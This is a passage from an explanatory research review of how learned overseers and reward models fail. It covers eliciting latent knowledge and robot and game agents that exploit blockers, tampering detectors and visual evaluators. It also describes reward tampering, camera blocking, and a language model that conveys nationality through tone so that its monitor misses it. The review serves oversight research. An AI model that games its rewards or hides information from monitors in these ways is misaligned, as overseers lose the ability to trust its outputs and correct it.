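Small changes in the world should usually produce small changes in the answers, so another proposal is to penalise sudden jumps. Suppose that in a series of thefts, a screen goes up in front of the camera faster each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. An honest reporter answers "stolen" every time, while a simulator switches to "safe" at the tenth. To penalise such jumps, developers would need a way to tell when two states of the world are close. The obvious measure is the distance between the predictor's internal states, but this can be misleading. If the predictor stores facts as something like sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its internal state but can represent a large change in the world.

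### Penalising complexity

The human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while the honest reporter only has to find where the predictor represents things like diamonds. That seems simpler, so a penalty on complexity might break the tie. Suppose training selects the reporter with the lowest value of

share of labels it gets wrong + λ × complexity

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The honest reporter's total is ε + λC_honest and the simulator's is λC_simulator, so training selects the honest reporter if

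λ(C_simulator − C_honest) > ε

With perfect labels, any advantage in simplicity is enough. With imperfect labels, the advantage has to outweigh the mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues object that the honest reporter may not be the simpler one. The simulator's model of a person stays the same size as the predictor grows, but the honest reporter's translation can keep growing. A predictor that represents the vault as a collection of atoms has no single place where it represents the diamond, so the honest reporter would need a long procedure for recognising one. The simulator may also be able to reuse part of the predictor, because a predictor that forecasts a world with people in it already contains a model of how they think.

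They see more promise in limiting computing time. An honest reporter can reuse what the predictor has already computed about the vault, while a simulator has to reproduce the person's reasoning from scratch. This helps only if that reasoning is slow on the training examples, and they leave open whether anyone could design such examples.

A related method penalizes the reporter for using the predictor's later calculations. The predictor normally computes that a thief has taken the diamond before it computes what the camera will show, so the honest reporter can stop sooner. In the counterexample, a careful thief disables the camera first and will go ahead only if nobody can find out. At that moment it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the thief will take it, so the simulator can answer before the honest reporter.

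At the time, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some method works in every case. For practical use, he and his colleagues recommended training many reporters with different penalties and data, and treating a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. Then only one reporter has to report a given problem accurately, provided that training hasn't encouraged any of them to raise false alarms.

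### What the impossibility theorems prove

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalized the problem with causal influence diagrams, in which circles stand for facts about the world, squares for an agent's decisions and diamonds for its reward. Arrows run from causes to effects, and arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe. For the leaking machine, arrows would run from the leak to the camera picture, from the picture to the evaluator's verdict, and from the verdict to the reward. No arrow would run directly from the leak to the reward, because the evaluator can only reward what the picture shows.

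Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it matches the facts, and *honest* if it is the one the agent considers most probable given what it observes. A football referee who relies on a linesman who is right 99% of the time gives an honest but untruthful decision whenever the linesman is wrong. Developers usually can't read an agent's beliefs, so they can't reward honesty directly, but they can reward truthful answers to questions whose answers they know. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, honest and truthful answers coincide for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information to settle the question.

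Rewarding an agent for agreeing with an evaluator can favor false reports when the agent can predict the evaluator's mistakes. Suppose the agent knows from a touch sensor that a covered machine is leaking, while the evaluator sees only a panel and answers "safe" nine times out of ten. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for each match, "leaking" gets 0.1 on average and "safe" gets 0.9. Now suppose the evaluator sees everything but presses the wrong button one time in ten, at random. Then "leaking" gets 0.9 on average and "safe" gets 0.1.

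Friedl and colleagues call a mistake *learnable* if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely answer differs from the answer most likely to be true. When the agent knows the answer to a yes-or-no question, this means the evaluator is wrong more than half the time in some situation the agent can recognise. They call an agent *robustly capable* if it chooses the best-scoring policy under every set of conditions used in training. Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, their general term for a human simulator.

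Real training data can meet this condition. Anthropic's testers usually approved clearly dangerous commands, so a model trained to predict their decisions would score best by approving such commands too, even if it could recognise the danger. But a real network does not find the best-scoring answer in every case, and it might never learn a rare or complicated exception. The proof also covers only the situations that arise in training. An agent could learn to answer "safe" for panels and remain honest about everything else.

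Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. During training, an agent that says what the evaluator believes earns the same reward as one that says what is true, and no agent earns more. Training that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may therefore produce an agent that says what the evaluator believes. Outside the training situations, that agent gives false answers wherever the evaluator would be wrong.

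The theorem is stated with "may" and gives no probability. By the same reasoning, such training may also produce an honest agent. The abstract describes the result as a limit on all feedback-based training that depends only on behaviour, but the theorem also requires indifference, a separate condition. A training algorithm can base every reward on behaviour and still tend to find simple solutions first. If that tendency favours honesty, the algorithm is not indifferent and the theorem doesn't apply. But Friedl and colleagues define indifference by what the developers know, so developers can't rely on a helpful tendency that nobody has established.

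This leaves two ways forward. One is to rely on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a training method to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The other is to use information from inside the model, for instance by basing feedback on its internal representations or by using mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for cases where the model predicts a good result for unusual internal reasons. Researchers have built measurement-tampering benchmarks to test such methods.

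### Which rule is training likely to favour?

Tyre and Wentworth (2023), in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, debated whether an AI trained on human ratings ends up pursuing what the raters care about or the ratings themselves. Tyre suggested that an AI would learn simple ideas first. If it were penalised for stabbing people and for shooting them, it might learn that hurting people is bad long before it had a detailed model of its raters, and the early lesson might last. The same could be true of an alarm predictor. A model needs some representation of leaks to forecast what will happen to the machine, but to predict whether anyone will notice a leak, it also has to represent the camera and the person.

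Tyre objected that this argument requires the AI to learn what stabbing and shooting have in common without generalising further to "whatever the raters mark down", which explains the ratings even better.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, took the opposing view in the claim that prompted the debate. He argued that human raters make predictable errors, so the best explanation of their ratings includes those errors. Wentworth agreed, and added that having a concept is different from acting on it. An AI may well form a concept of human happiness, but wherever happiness and high ratings diverge in training, pursuing the ratings earns more reward. Similarly, an alarm predictor could represent the hidden leak internally and still base its output on whether a person would see it.

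Skade's *What Values May an AI Learn?* compares the two rules using a hypothetical network that learns to predict human ratings of a chatbot's answers from the chatbot's internal calculations. The network could reward honesty by comparing each answer with what the chatbot believes, or reward saying what the user believes by comparing the answer with the chatbot's model of the user, which the chatbot already needs for predicting replies. The two comparisons seem about equally complicated. Whenever raters miss a false answer or wrongly mark down a true one, training weakens the honesty rule and strengthens the other.

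In the inequality for the complexity penalty, Tyre's argument concerns the left side, how much simpler the honest rule is, and Yudkowsky's concerns the right side, how often people make predictable mistakes. The right side is easier to measure, and it can be large when the people giving feedback are hurried or inattentive, as Anthropic's testers were. An alarm predictor trained on reactions like theirs will probably learn what people notice. When careful people label cases they fully understand, the right side is close to zero and the outcome depends on the left, which neither argument measures. Even Wentworth accepted that with all-knowing raters the pressure towards ratings would disappear, and simplicity or something else would determine the outcome, much as in Theorem 5.2.

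Skade assumes that the network starts untrained, but notes that current language models first learn from human writing, which probably contributes a good deal to their mostly acceptable behaviour. An alarm predictor built on such a model would have a concept of danger before it was trained on any labels. It would also have learned a great deal about what people notice and believe, so both rules would be easy to learn.

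The Alignment Research Center describes how training could also produce a reporter that translates honestly where the predictor represents the world in one way and simulates a person where it represents the world in another. Such a reporter could reveal every hidden leak in a test and still miss a hidden fire.

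## What happens when simulated agents face a learned overseer?

In a simulator, researchers know the true state at every timestep, so they can count the dangers that a learned overseer misses. They can also train an agent long enough to see whether it finds the gaps that the theory allows.

### The Blocker in three Atari games

Saunders and colleagues chose one outcome in each of three Atari games to treat as a catastrophe, since nothing in these games is really catastrophic. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle into a zone near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. A person can prevent any of these by changing the agent's action at the last moment, so the overseer doesn't need to be good at the game.

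Saunders and Sastry oversaw the agents themselves for about 4.5 hours, watching every frame of the slowed-down game and blocking catastrophic actions. The Blocker, the classifier that imitates their decisions, then took over at full speed for 12 to 24 hours. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents overseen by the Blocker caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well.

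In Pong, the same Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by other agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. This is limited evidence that the Blocker resists exploitation, because that agent had learned to head for the zone, not to look for positions that the Blocker misjudges. Entering the zone also earns nothing in ordinary Pong, so the game gave agents no reason to look for such positions.

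Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them. The catastrophe rate fell but never reached zero, even when the penalty exceeded anything the agent could gain. In Pong, this happened because an agent that avoids the zone stops experiencing the penalty, and further training makes it forget what it learned. Even after one agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. So an agent can keep causing catastrophes without finding a flaw in the overseer.

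### The corner of the screen

In Road Runner, an agent can score more points by losing a life at exactly the right moment. It then repeats part of the first level, where it earns more than on the second, which takes a long time to master.

An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual form of this trick, and deaths were rare for most of the first 16 million frames. Then the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the agent running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. The Blocker didn't prevent these deaths, presumably because a bird at the top of the screen looked unlike the birds in its training images.

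Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, then retrained it.

| Oversight in Road Runner | Deaths per frame | Average frames between deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.005 | 200 |
| Blocker before the correction | 0.002 | 500 |
| Blocker after the correction | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

The deaths in the corner were predictor errors, because the bird and the coyote were in plain view and a person shown the same frames would have intervened. The wrong labels were human mistakes that people could correct by looking at the same pictures again.

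Nothing in the experiment suggests that the agent planned to deceive anyone. It tried actions partly at random, built no model of the game for planning ahead, and had no need to represent the Blocker or the person behind it. The agent lost reward when the Blocker recognised an attempt to die and gained points when the Blocker missed one. Over millions of frames, that difference was enough to lead the agent to the corner. Saunders and colleagues call this a random search for adversarial examples, meaning inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The death rate had jumped briefly a few times before, but the score fell each time, so the agent wasn't exploiting those earlier failures of the Blocker.

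A larger penalty would not have helped, as a small example in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) makes clear. A safe action earns 0. An unsafe one earns 1 and has a true cost of 1, but the learned cost model has never met the unsafe event and predicts a cost of 0 for both. Training subtracts β times the predicted cost, and increases β for as long as real violations continue. The two actions then score

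safe: 0 − β × 0 = 0

unsafe: 1 − β × 0 = 1

so the unsafe action wins however large β becomes. The measured violations reveal that something is wrong, but they can't push the policy towards the safe action, because the cost model treats the two actions alike.

### Asking about dangers before they happen

The Blocker learned only from situations that an agent had reached. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method that looks for gaps in a reward model before the agent acts. ReQueST trains a model of the environment on recorded experience, uses it to invent short sequences of states, and asks a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The reward model learns from the labels, and the cycle repeats.

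ReQueST generates some sequences to maximise disagreement between several copies of the reward model, and others to differ as much as possible from anything already labelled. It also searches for sequences with the lowest and highest predicted reward. The low-reward search produces examples of danger that an agent would rarely meet. The high-reward search can reveal the same kind of flaw that the Road Runner agent found, a bad state with a good score, but a person labels that state before any agent exploits it.

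In one test of ReQueST, an agent had to reach a goal in a square area without entering a trap. During training it started near the goal and far from the trap. In the final test it started in the opposite corner, with the trap in its way. At first the reward model gave its highest scores to that corner, because the only good states in its training data lay slightly in that direction. ReQueST proposed the corner, the user labelled it neutral, and the error disappeared. The final model recognised 100% of unsafe states, and the agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods, which requested labels only for states that the agent had visited, recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

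Reddy and colleagues designed this task so that imagination would help. When the agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods and sometimes did worse. The users were also simulated. A program with access to the true rewards supplied every label, so observer error was impossible.

If real people saw only the finished picture of the panel over the leak, they would label it safe, so ReQueST would do little about it. A longer imagined sequence could help by showing the robot fetching the panel while the leak was still visible. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unable to judge complex behaviour, such as managing a public transport system, and suggest combining ReQueST with methods that help people judge it.

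*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated users with human contractors and trained the environment model on safe human behaviour. In a 3D object-collection task, unsafe behaviour was about a tenth as common as under standard reinforcement learning. We can't tell from this figure alone whether the model or the contractors missed the remaining dangers. *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications* objects that both versions need a lot of computation to generate varied sequences, and that agents can still reach unsafe states after deployment.

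Later work has reduced the need for human labels. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) deals with datasets with few or no accidents. It uses a learned model of the environment to generate unsafe states, and a language model to produce a cautious cost function. Its guarantee assumes that the environment's real behaviour always falls within the range its models predict, so it doesn't cover dangers outside that range.

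*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) penalises uncertainty, much as a commenter on Byrnes's essay proposed. When its agents swung up a pole on a simulated cart, more pessimism kept them consistently within the safety limits without significantly reducing performance. This result is encouraging for dangers that look unfamiliar, like the bird in the corner, but not for dangers like the covered leak.

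### Intervention models since 2025

Some newer robotics systems use a learned overseer but keep a person as backup. In *UniIntervene* (2026), a learned module tracks whether the robot's prospects are getting worse and overrides the policy with a recovery movement when a risk score crosses a threshold. If the recovery fails, a person can take over. *UniIntervene++* (2026) also trains the intervention agent alongside the policy. Training them together might close a gap like the corner in Road Runner soon after the policy finds it, if something reveals the failure.

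People's interventions are also an imperfect guide to danger. *Q-OIL* (2026) compared methods for predicting when people would intervene, using held-out human data. One method predicted an intervention whenever the robot's action seemed worse than the best one available. It anticipated 45% of the real interventions, but only 11% of its predictions were correct. Random guesses at people's average rate scored 8% on both measures. A method that looked for a recent lack of progress did best on both, which suggests that people often intervene because a robot is stuck. An agent trained to avoid such interventions might learn to appear to be making progress.

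Accidents under a learned overseer can also happen because it intervenes too late. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), a learned safety policy takes over whenever the exploring agent seems to be in danger. In a version of the pole-balancing task CartPole, every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken control, so the system had detected the danger but switched too late. One safety policy made no mistakes in three training runs, while the worst made more than 25. Researchers therefore can't measure exploitation by counting accidents unless they also check what the overseer predicted at the time.

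### Moving the blocks that carry the reward

The Atari agents could change what happened in the game but not how the Blocker observed it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studied agents that could change their own feedback. In its 3D simulator, REALab, the distance between two blocks encodes the reward that the learning algorithm receives, so an agent can change it by pushing a block. The intended task was to collect small apples worth 1 each, then unlock a door and collect a large apple worth 10.

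Ordinary reinforcement learning led to tampering in 78% of episodes and an average true return of 1.0. An agent whose reward didn't pass through the blocks earned 14.8. It still disturbed the blocks enough to count as tampering in 6% of episodes, although it gained nothing by doing so.

Uesato and colleagues then trained a neural network to detect tampering, using recordings of agents that tampered and agents that had no reason to. The detector caught every episode in which a separate agent, trained without it, tampered. When they trained an agent against the detector, they lowered its reward as the estimated probability of tampering rose and ended the episode if that probability passed 50%. This agent ended up tampering in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without triggering an early end. It turned back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, instead of moving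 one directly into position.

This is probably the clearest simulated example of a learned overseer that passes its test and then fails under training. The test agent came from the same kind of training as the examples of tampering, so the test gave little evidence about how the detector would handle other ways of moving the blocks. A person watching the agent shuffle them would probably have noticed, so this is probably another predictor error. The same detector was useful when the agent had nothing to gain from evading it, and cut disturbances by the agent with the protected reward from 6% of episodes to 2%.

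Uesato and colleagues propose a remedy called decoupled approval. First, an overseer rates each action by how good it is for the long run, so the agent can aim for the best immediate rating and ignore later ones. Second, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one, asks for a rating of the other, and learns only from that rating.

Suppose the agent is equally likely to pick an apple, which has a true rating of 1, or push a block, which has a true rating of 0 but adds 100 to the next rating. If the agent receives a rating for the action it took, picking scores 1 and pushing scores 100. With decoupling, the agent pushes the block half the time regardless of which action it asks about. The average rating is then 51 for picking and 50 for pushing, which preserves the true difference of 1.

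The general proof works the same way. Write k for the action the agent asks about, δ for its true rating, c for the distortion, and g for the change to the policy that would make k more likely. The average update is

E[(δ + c) × g] = E[δ × g] + E[c] × E[g]

The distortion separates from g because the agent draws the two actions independently. Since E[g] is always zero, the distortion drops out.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
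| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning estimates the value of each action, while policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly. With approval alone, agents tampered when they came across a block on the way to an apple, but they didn't seek blocks out. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The better version earned 13.7, about 7% less than the agent with the protected reward.

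The proof assumes that tampering distorts every rating by the same amount, so it doesn't hold if an action raises only its own rating. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. Decoupling also doesn't correct mistakes in the judgements it protects from tampering. The experiment didn't test whether people would judge the actions correctly, because its ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards.

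It does change what people judge, though. With the leaking machine, they decide whether the robot should put a panel over it, rather than whether the picture looks safe afterwards. A person who can still see the leak would say no. The drawback is that people must imagine the results of actions the robot may never take.

### Blocking the camera

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies tampering that takes several steps to prepare. In its Camera Dropbox environment, an agent on a four-by-four grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so blocking the camera earns at least 1.5, while the intended solution earns less than 1. The camera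 is a fixed rule, not a learned model, and nothing penalises the agent for blocking it, so the detection threshold in the leak example offers no protection.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the push that blocks the camera some of the credit for the second box, which comes many steps later. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", cuts this link. It trains the agent to maximise

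immediate reward + overseer's approval

for the current step only. The approval is an estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. Farquhar and colleagues computed it from a policy that solves the task as intended, so blocking the camera earned no credit for the second box.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the results Farquhar and colleagues released, ordinary training ended with cheating in 91.5% of episodes and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. MONA also retrained an agent that began by always blocking the camera, so its success can't depend only on the agent never coming across the trick.

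In another of their experiments, a language model summarised invented loan applications and then accepted or rejected each one from its summary alone. A second model, the learned monitor, penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. In the data, nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it correctly only 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one earned −1, so the best possible average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

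A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning beat this score and received almost no penalties from the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the model was trained with MONA instead, its decisions didn't depend on nationality.

The monitor clearly missed what the model was doing, but the penalty may not have taught the model to hide it. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still conveyed nationality through tone. They suspect that the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training.

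In one variant, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used its score as the approval. Even under MONA, the agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of the summary. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its measured results.

MONA lowers performance because the agent learns to plan ahead only in ways the overseer recognises as useful, so it gives up strategies that people wouldn't foresee, both good and bad. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025. MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes a single step. If a robot can cover a leak in one action and is immediately rewarded for a picture that raises no alarm, MONA leaves that incentive in place.

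The overseer in Camera Dropbox had exact knowledge of the intended solution, which a real one would lack. Heath replaced that overseer with two simple classifiers, one estimating the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of cheating, and used the difference as approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. An agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat, so it is still unclear whether learned approval would prevent cheating in an agent trained long enough to be competent.

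## Do robots exploit models that judge them from images and video?

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using human comparisons of short clips from a single camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

A camera records an object's direction but not its distance, so a hand in front of a ball can look like a hand around it. The people watching thought they saw a grasp, which was an observer error, and the policy didn't need a model of them to cause it. Presumably some early movements happened to look like grasps, people preferred those clips, and training made the movements more common. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

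Robotics researchers now often replace human judges with a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and scores how well a video matches an instruction. These models can't see what the camera misses, and they also make mistakes that a person watching the same video would not.

### Mistakes on ordinary footage

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 videos of real robots. Each model scored the outcome of each video from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), and the researchers compared these scores with human-checked labels. The best model, their own RoboReward-8B, was off by 0.67 points on average. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained specifically for robotics, was off by 0.91.

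Some of the mistakes were basic. In one video, the gripper slips to the side of a drawer handle and the drawer stays shut, but Gemini Robotics-ER gave it 5 out of 5. It gave only 2 to a robot that opened the drawer. It also gave 5 to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. When Lee and colleagues prompted the model to describe the first video, its description had the fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling back. They suggest that the model fills in how such a task usually goes from partial evidence.

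One cause is a shortage of failures in the training data, because most robot recordings are successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues created failure examples from successful recordings by pairing a video with an instruction it doesn't satisfy, or by cutting the video off early. Without these examples, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, found the same optimism in both their simulator and their reward model. The simulator was a video-generating model. When trained on expert demonstrations, it predicted success in 11 of 20 clips where the real robot had failed. Adding footage of the robot's own attempts, including failures, to the training data cut this to 1 in 20. The reward model, which judged whether an attempt had succeeded, classed 8 of 18 failed attempts as successful when asked for a plain yes or no. Accepting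 an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced false positives.

A stricter threshold removes only low-confidence approvals, some of which may be real successes. This trade-off was reasonable for Guo and colleagues because their policy learned by imitating the approved attempts, and imitating a failure probably does more harm than missing a success.

The wording of the instruction also affects the score. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) kept each video fixed and reworded the task. One model scored the same video 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". Rewording sometimes switched a video's score between failing (1 or 2) and passing (4 or 5). When the rewording turned an action into a goal or the reverse, this happened to 61% of videos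 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 16% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11% with RoboReward-8B. The last figure may be too low, because the videos come from the same collection as RoboReward's training data, although the tasks differ. Larger models were no more consistent. Penalising a small model during training for giving different scores to equivalent wordings cut its rate of such switches from 20% to 6%.

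A robot can't choose how its instruction is worded, so it can't exploit this weakness directly. But training often uses a single wording, so any mistakes that wording causes stay the same for the whole run.

Jeung and colleagues had each model pick the best of 20 videos but didn't train any policies. The models that contradicted themselves more tended to pick worse videos. Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm on two tasks, with the following success rates over 20 trials each.

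| Source of the reward | Moving the toy monkey | Opening the drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The less accurate evaluator produced the weaker robot. The robot may have learned to exploit the evaluator, but random mistakes by the evaluator would also slow learning. To find out whether exploitation occurred, researchers have to look at what the failed attempts have in common and whether training made that kind of failure more frequent.

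### When training multiplies a mistake

In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues trained robot policies against fixed visual evaluators. They read the true outcome from the simulator's record of joint positions and contacts, which the evaluators never received. In the main task, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer was already partly open. If the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out, the researchers counted this as a wrong-object failure.

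The robot used a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a movement. Over 5,040 attempts per run, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, adjusted the part of the network that does the refining. The main evaluator was Robometer, a robot reward model that estimates the probability of success from eight frames of video. Luo and colleagues also tested RoboReward-8B and Robometer's published training recipe, which rewards progress and ends an attempt once Robometer detects success. As a control, they rewarded the policy for how far the middle drawer had really opened.

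Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training changed these rates as follows.

| Reward used in training | Success (percentage points) | Wrong-object failures (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True opening of the drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

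Training on Robometer raised Robometer's average score by 0.137, more than twice the 0.062 gained by training on the true outcome, but it produced fewer successes. The effect also appeared on a physical robot. In 120 trials per condition, training on Robometer raised wrong-object failures from 8.3% to 24.2%, compared with 10% after training on the true outcome.

A developer could easily miss this, because the success rate went up. Robometer also looked accurate before training: a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But 83% of the failures were attempts that opened neither drawer far enough to count, and successes outscored those 91% of the time. Against wrong-object failures the figure was 54%, hardly better than a coin toss. The overall figure is the weighted average of the two:

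0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

A person watching the video could presumably see which drawer had moved, so the mistakes were the model's and not a human observer's. Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos with different instructions to find the cause. With "pick up the cup", Robometer's scores fell to almost nothing. With "open the top drawer", it still scored videos of the middle drawer higher, at 0.75 against 0.60. Its scores seem to reflect whether a robot is opening a drawer, but not which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward-8B had the same weakness, even though Lee and colleagues had trained it on mismatched instructions to make its scores depend on the wording.

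It may seem odd that wrong-object failures increased when Robometer scored successes slightly higher. Luo and colleagues explain this with a known result about training that penalises a policy for moving away from where it started. The best policy under such a penalty gives each possible attempt

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average of the attempts it can replace. In the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. A wrong-object failure therefore didn't have to outscore a success. It only had to outscore the fumbling that made up most of the early attempts.

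Luo and colleagues tested this explanation on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy cube of nearly the same red. The untrained policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it did so instead of stacking the target. Robometer gave higher scores when the robot took a cube from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. Before training, they predicted that the policy would learn to stack the decoy only if the decoy was in the favoured position. With the decoy there, training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. With the two cubes swapped, training reduced it from 18% to zero and raised the success rate above 80%.

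### Where exploitation was rare

Luo and colleagues also trained policies that could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 29 settings. With Robometer, this happened in all five drawer runs, two of five stacking runs with the near-red decoy, and no stacking runs with a blue one. With LIV, an older model that measures how well the final picture matches the instruction, wrong stacks increased in all four runs with the blue decoy and none with the near-red one.

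In six drawer runs, LIV never clearly increased wrong-object failures, but it didn't clearly increase successes either. In one run its score rose while successes and wrong-object failures both fell, so the policy had moved towards another kind of failure that LIV scored well. An evaluator can therefore pass a test for one exploit and still be a poor guide.

In the drawer runs with Robometer, by contrast, this limited training made the policy much worse. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 in 64 attempts and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54, while Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79. The same kind of training on the true outcome produced 54 successes. The attempts Robometer scored highest in this run were mostly failures, and harder optimisation selected them.

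Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, report a case in which the evaluator stayed accurate after a robot was trained against it. They adapted a vision-language model to estimate a robot's progress from single frames, then trained a simulated robot to score well on it. On a standard measure of how well scores separate good states from bad ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the unchanged evaluator scored 0.874 on attempts by the original policy and 0.950 on attempts by a trained one. The second score should have been lower than the first if the policy had learned to exploit the evaluator heavily.

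Wu and colleagues did little training, though. Success rose only from 55.6% to 58.9%, compared with 60.7% for a policy rewarded by the simulator itself, and they trained one policy per condition for about 768,000 steps. The Blocker in Road Runner mostly worked for far longer than that before the agent found the corner of the screen. An overall measure of accuracy can also hide a specific exploit, as it did with Robometer.

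Wu and colleagues also found that a poor evaluator can make a robot perform worse even if the robot was never trained to exploit it. They used scores from an ordinary vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, to choose which of a real robot's recorded attempts the robot should imitate. Its success rate at opening a drawer fell from 46.7% to 18.3%. When they used scores from their adapted model instead, the rate rose from 46.7% to 61.7%. The recordings came from the original policy, which had never trained against either evaluator, so the difference came from scoring mistakes on ordinary footage.

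### Predicting and repairing the failure

Developers can use the formula to run a test before training. They record a few hundred attempts by the untrained policy, label the outcomes, and check whether any kind of failure scores above the average of the attempts it could replace. The test gave the right answer in all nine of the main studies by Luo and colleagues, who made the prediction before training in seven of them. But somebody has to think of the failure first, and the untrained policy has to produce it at least occasionally, so the test would not reveal a trick that first appears halfway through training.

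Luo and colleagues also found a fix. After each attempt, software returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the video again, and gives the new frames to Robometer. Pulling out the upper drawer then earns no reward, because the new video shows the drawer in its original position. With this reward, success rose by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-object failures rose by only 1.9, about the same as with the true outcome. Cancelling the reward whenever another object moved by more than a millimetre did not work. Of the untrained policy's 88 successes, 85 had nudged another drawer, and training on this rule cut successes to 25.

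### Detecting success and detecting danger

None of these robotics studies trained a policy against a visual detector of hazards. Their evaluators scored success or progress, so a robot that blocked the camera should have earned nothing. In Lee and colleagues' scoring guide, for example, a final frame that shows no change relevant to the goal gets the lowest score. An alarm predictor may give the same blocked view its best score. Many objects and positions would hide a leak from the camera, so a policy is probably more likely to hide one by chance than to produce a convincing imitation of a grasp by chance.

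People may well find a blocked camera alarming, but ordinary data preparation can remove the examples a predictor would need to learn this. When Lee and colleagues generated extra training examples, they instructed an automatic checker to reject any video too unclear to judge. This is sensible for a success detector, which needs reliable labels. For an alarm predictor, the same filter would discard the cases in which a person is worried because they can't see, and the model's predictions for obscured views would be guesses.

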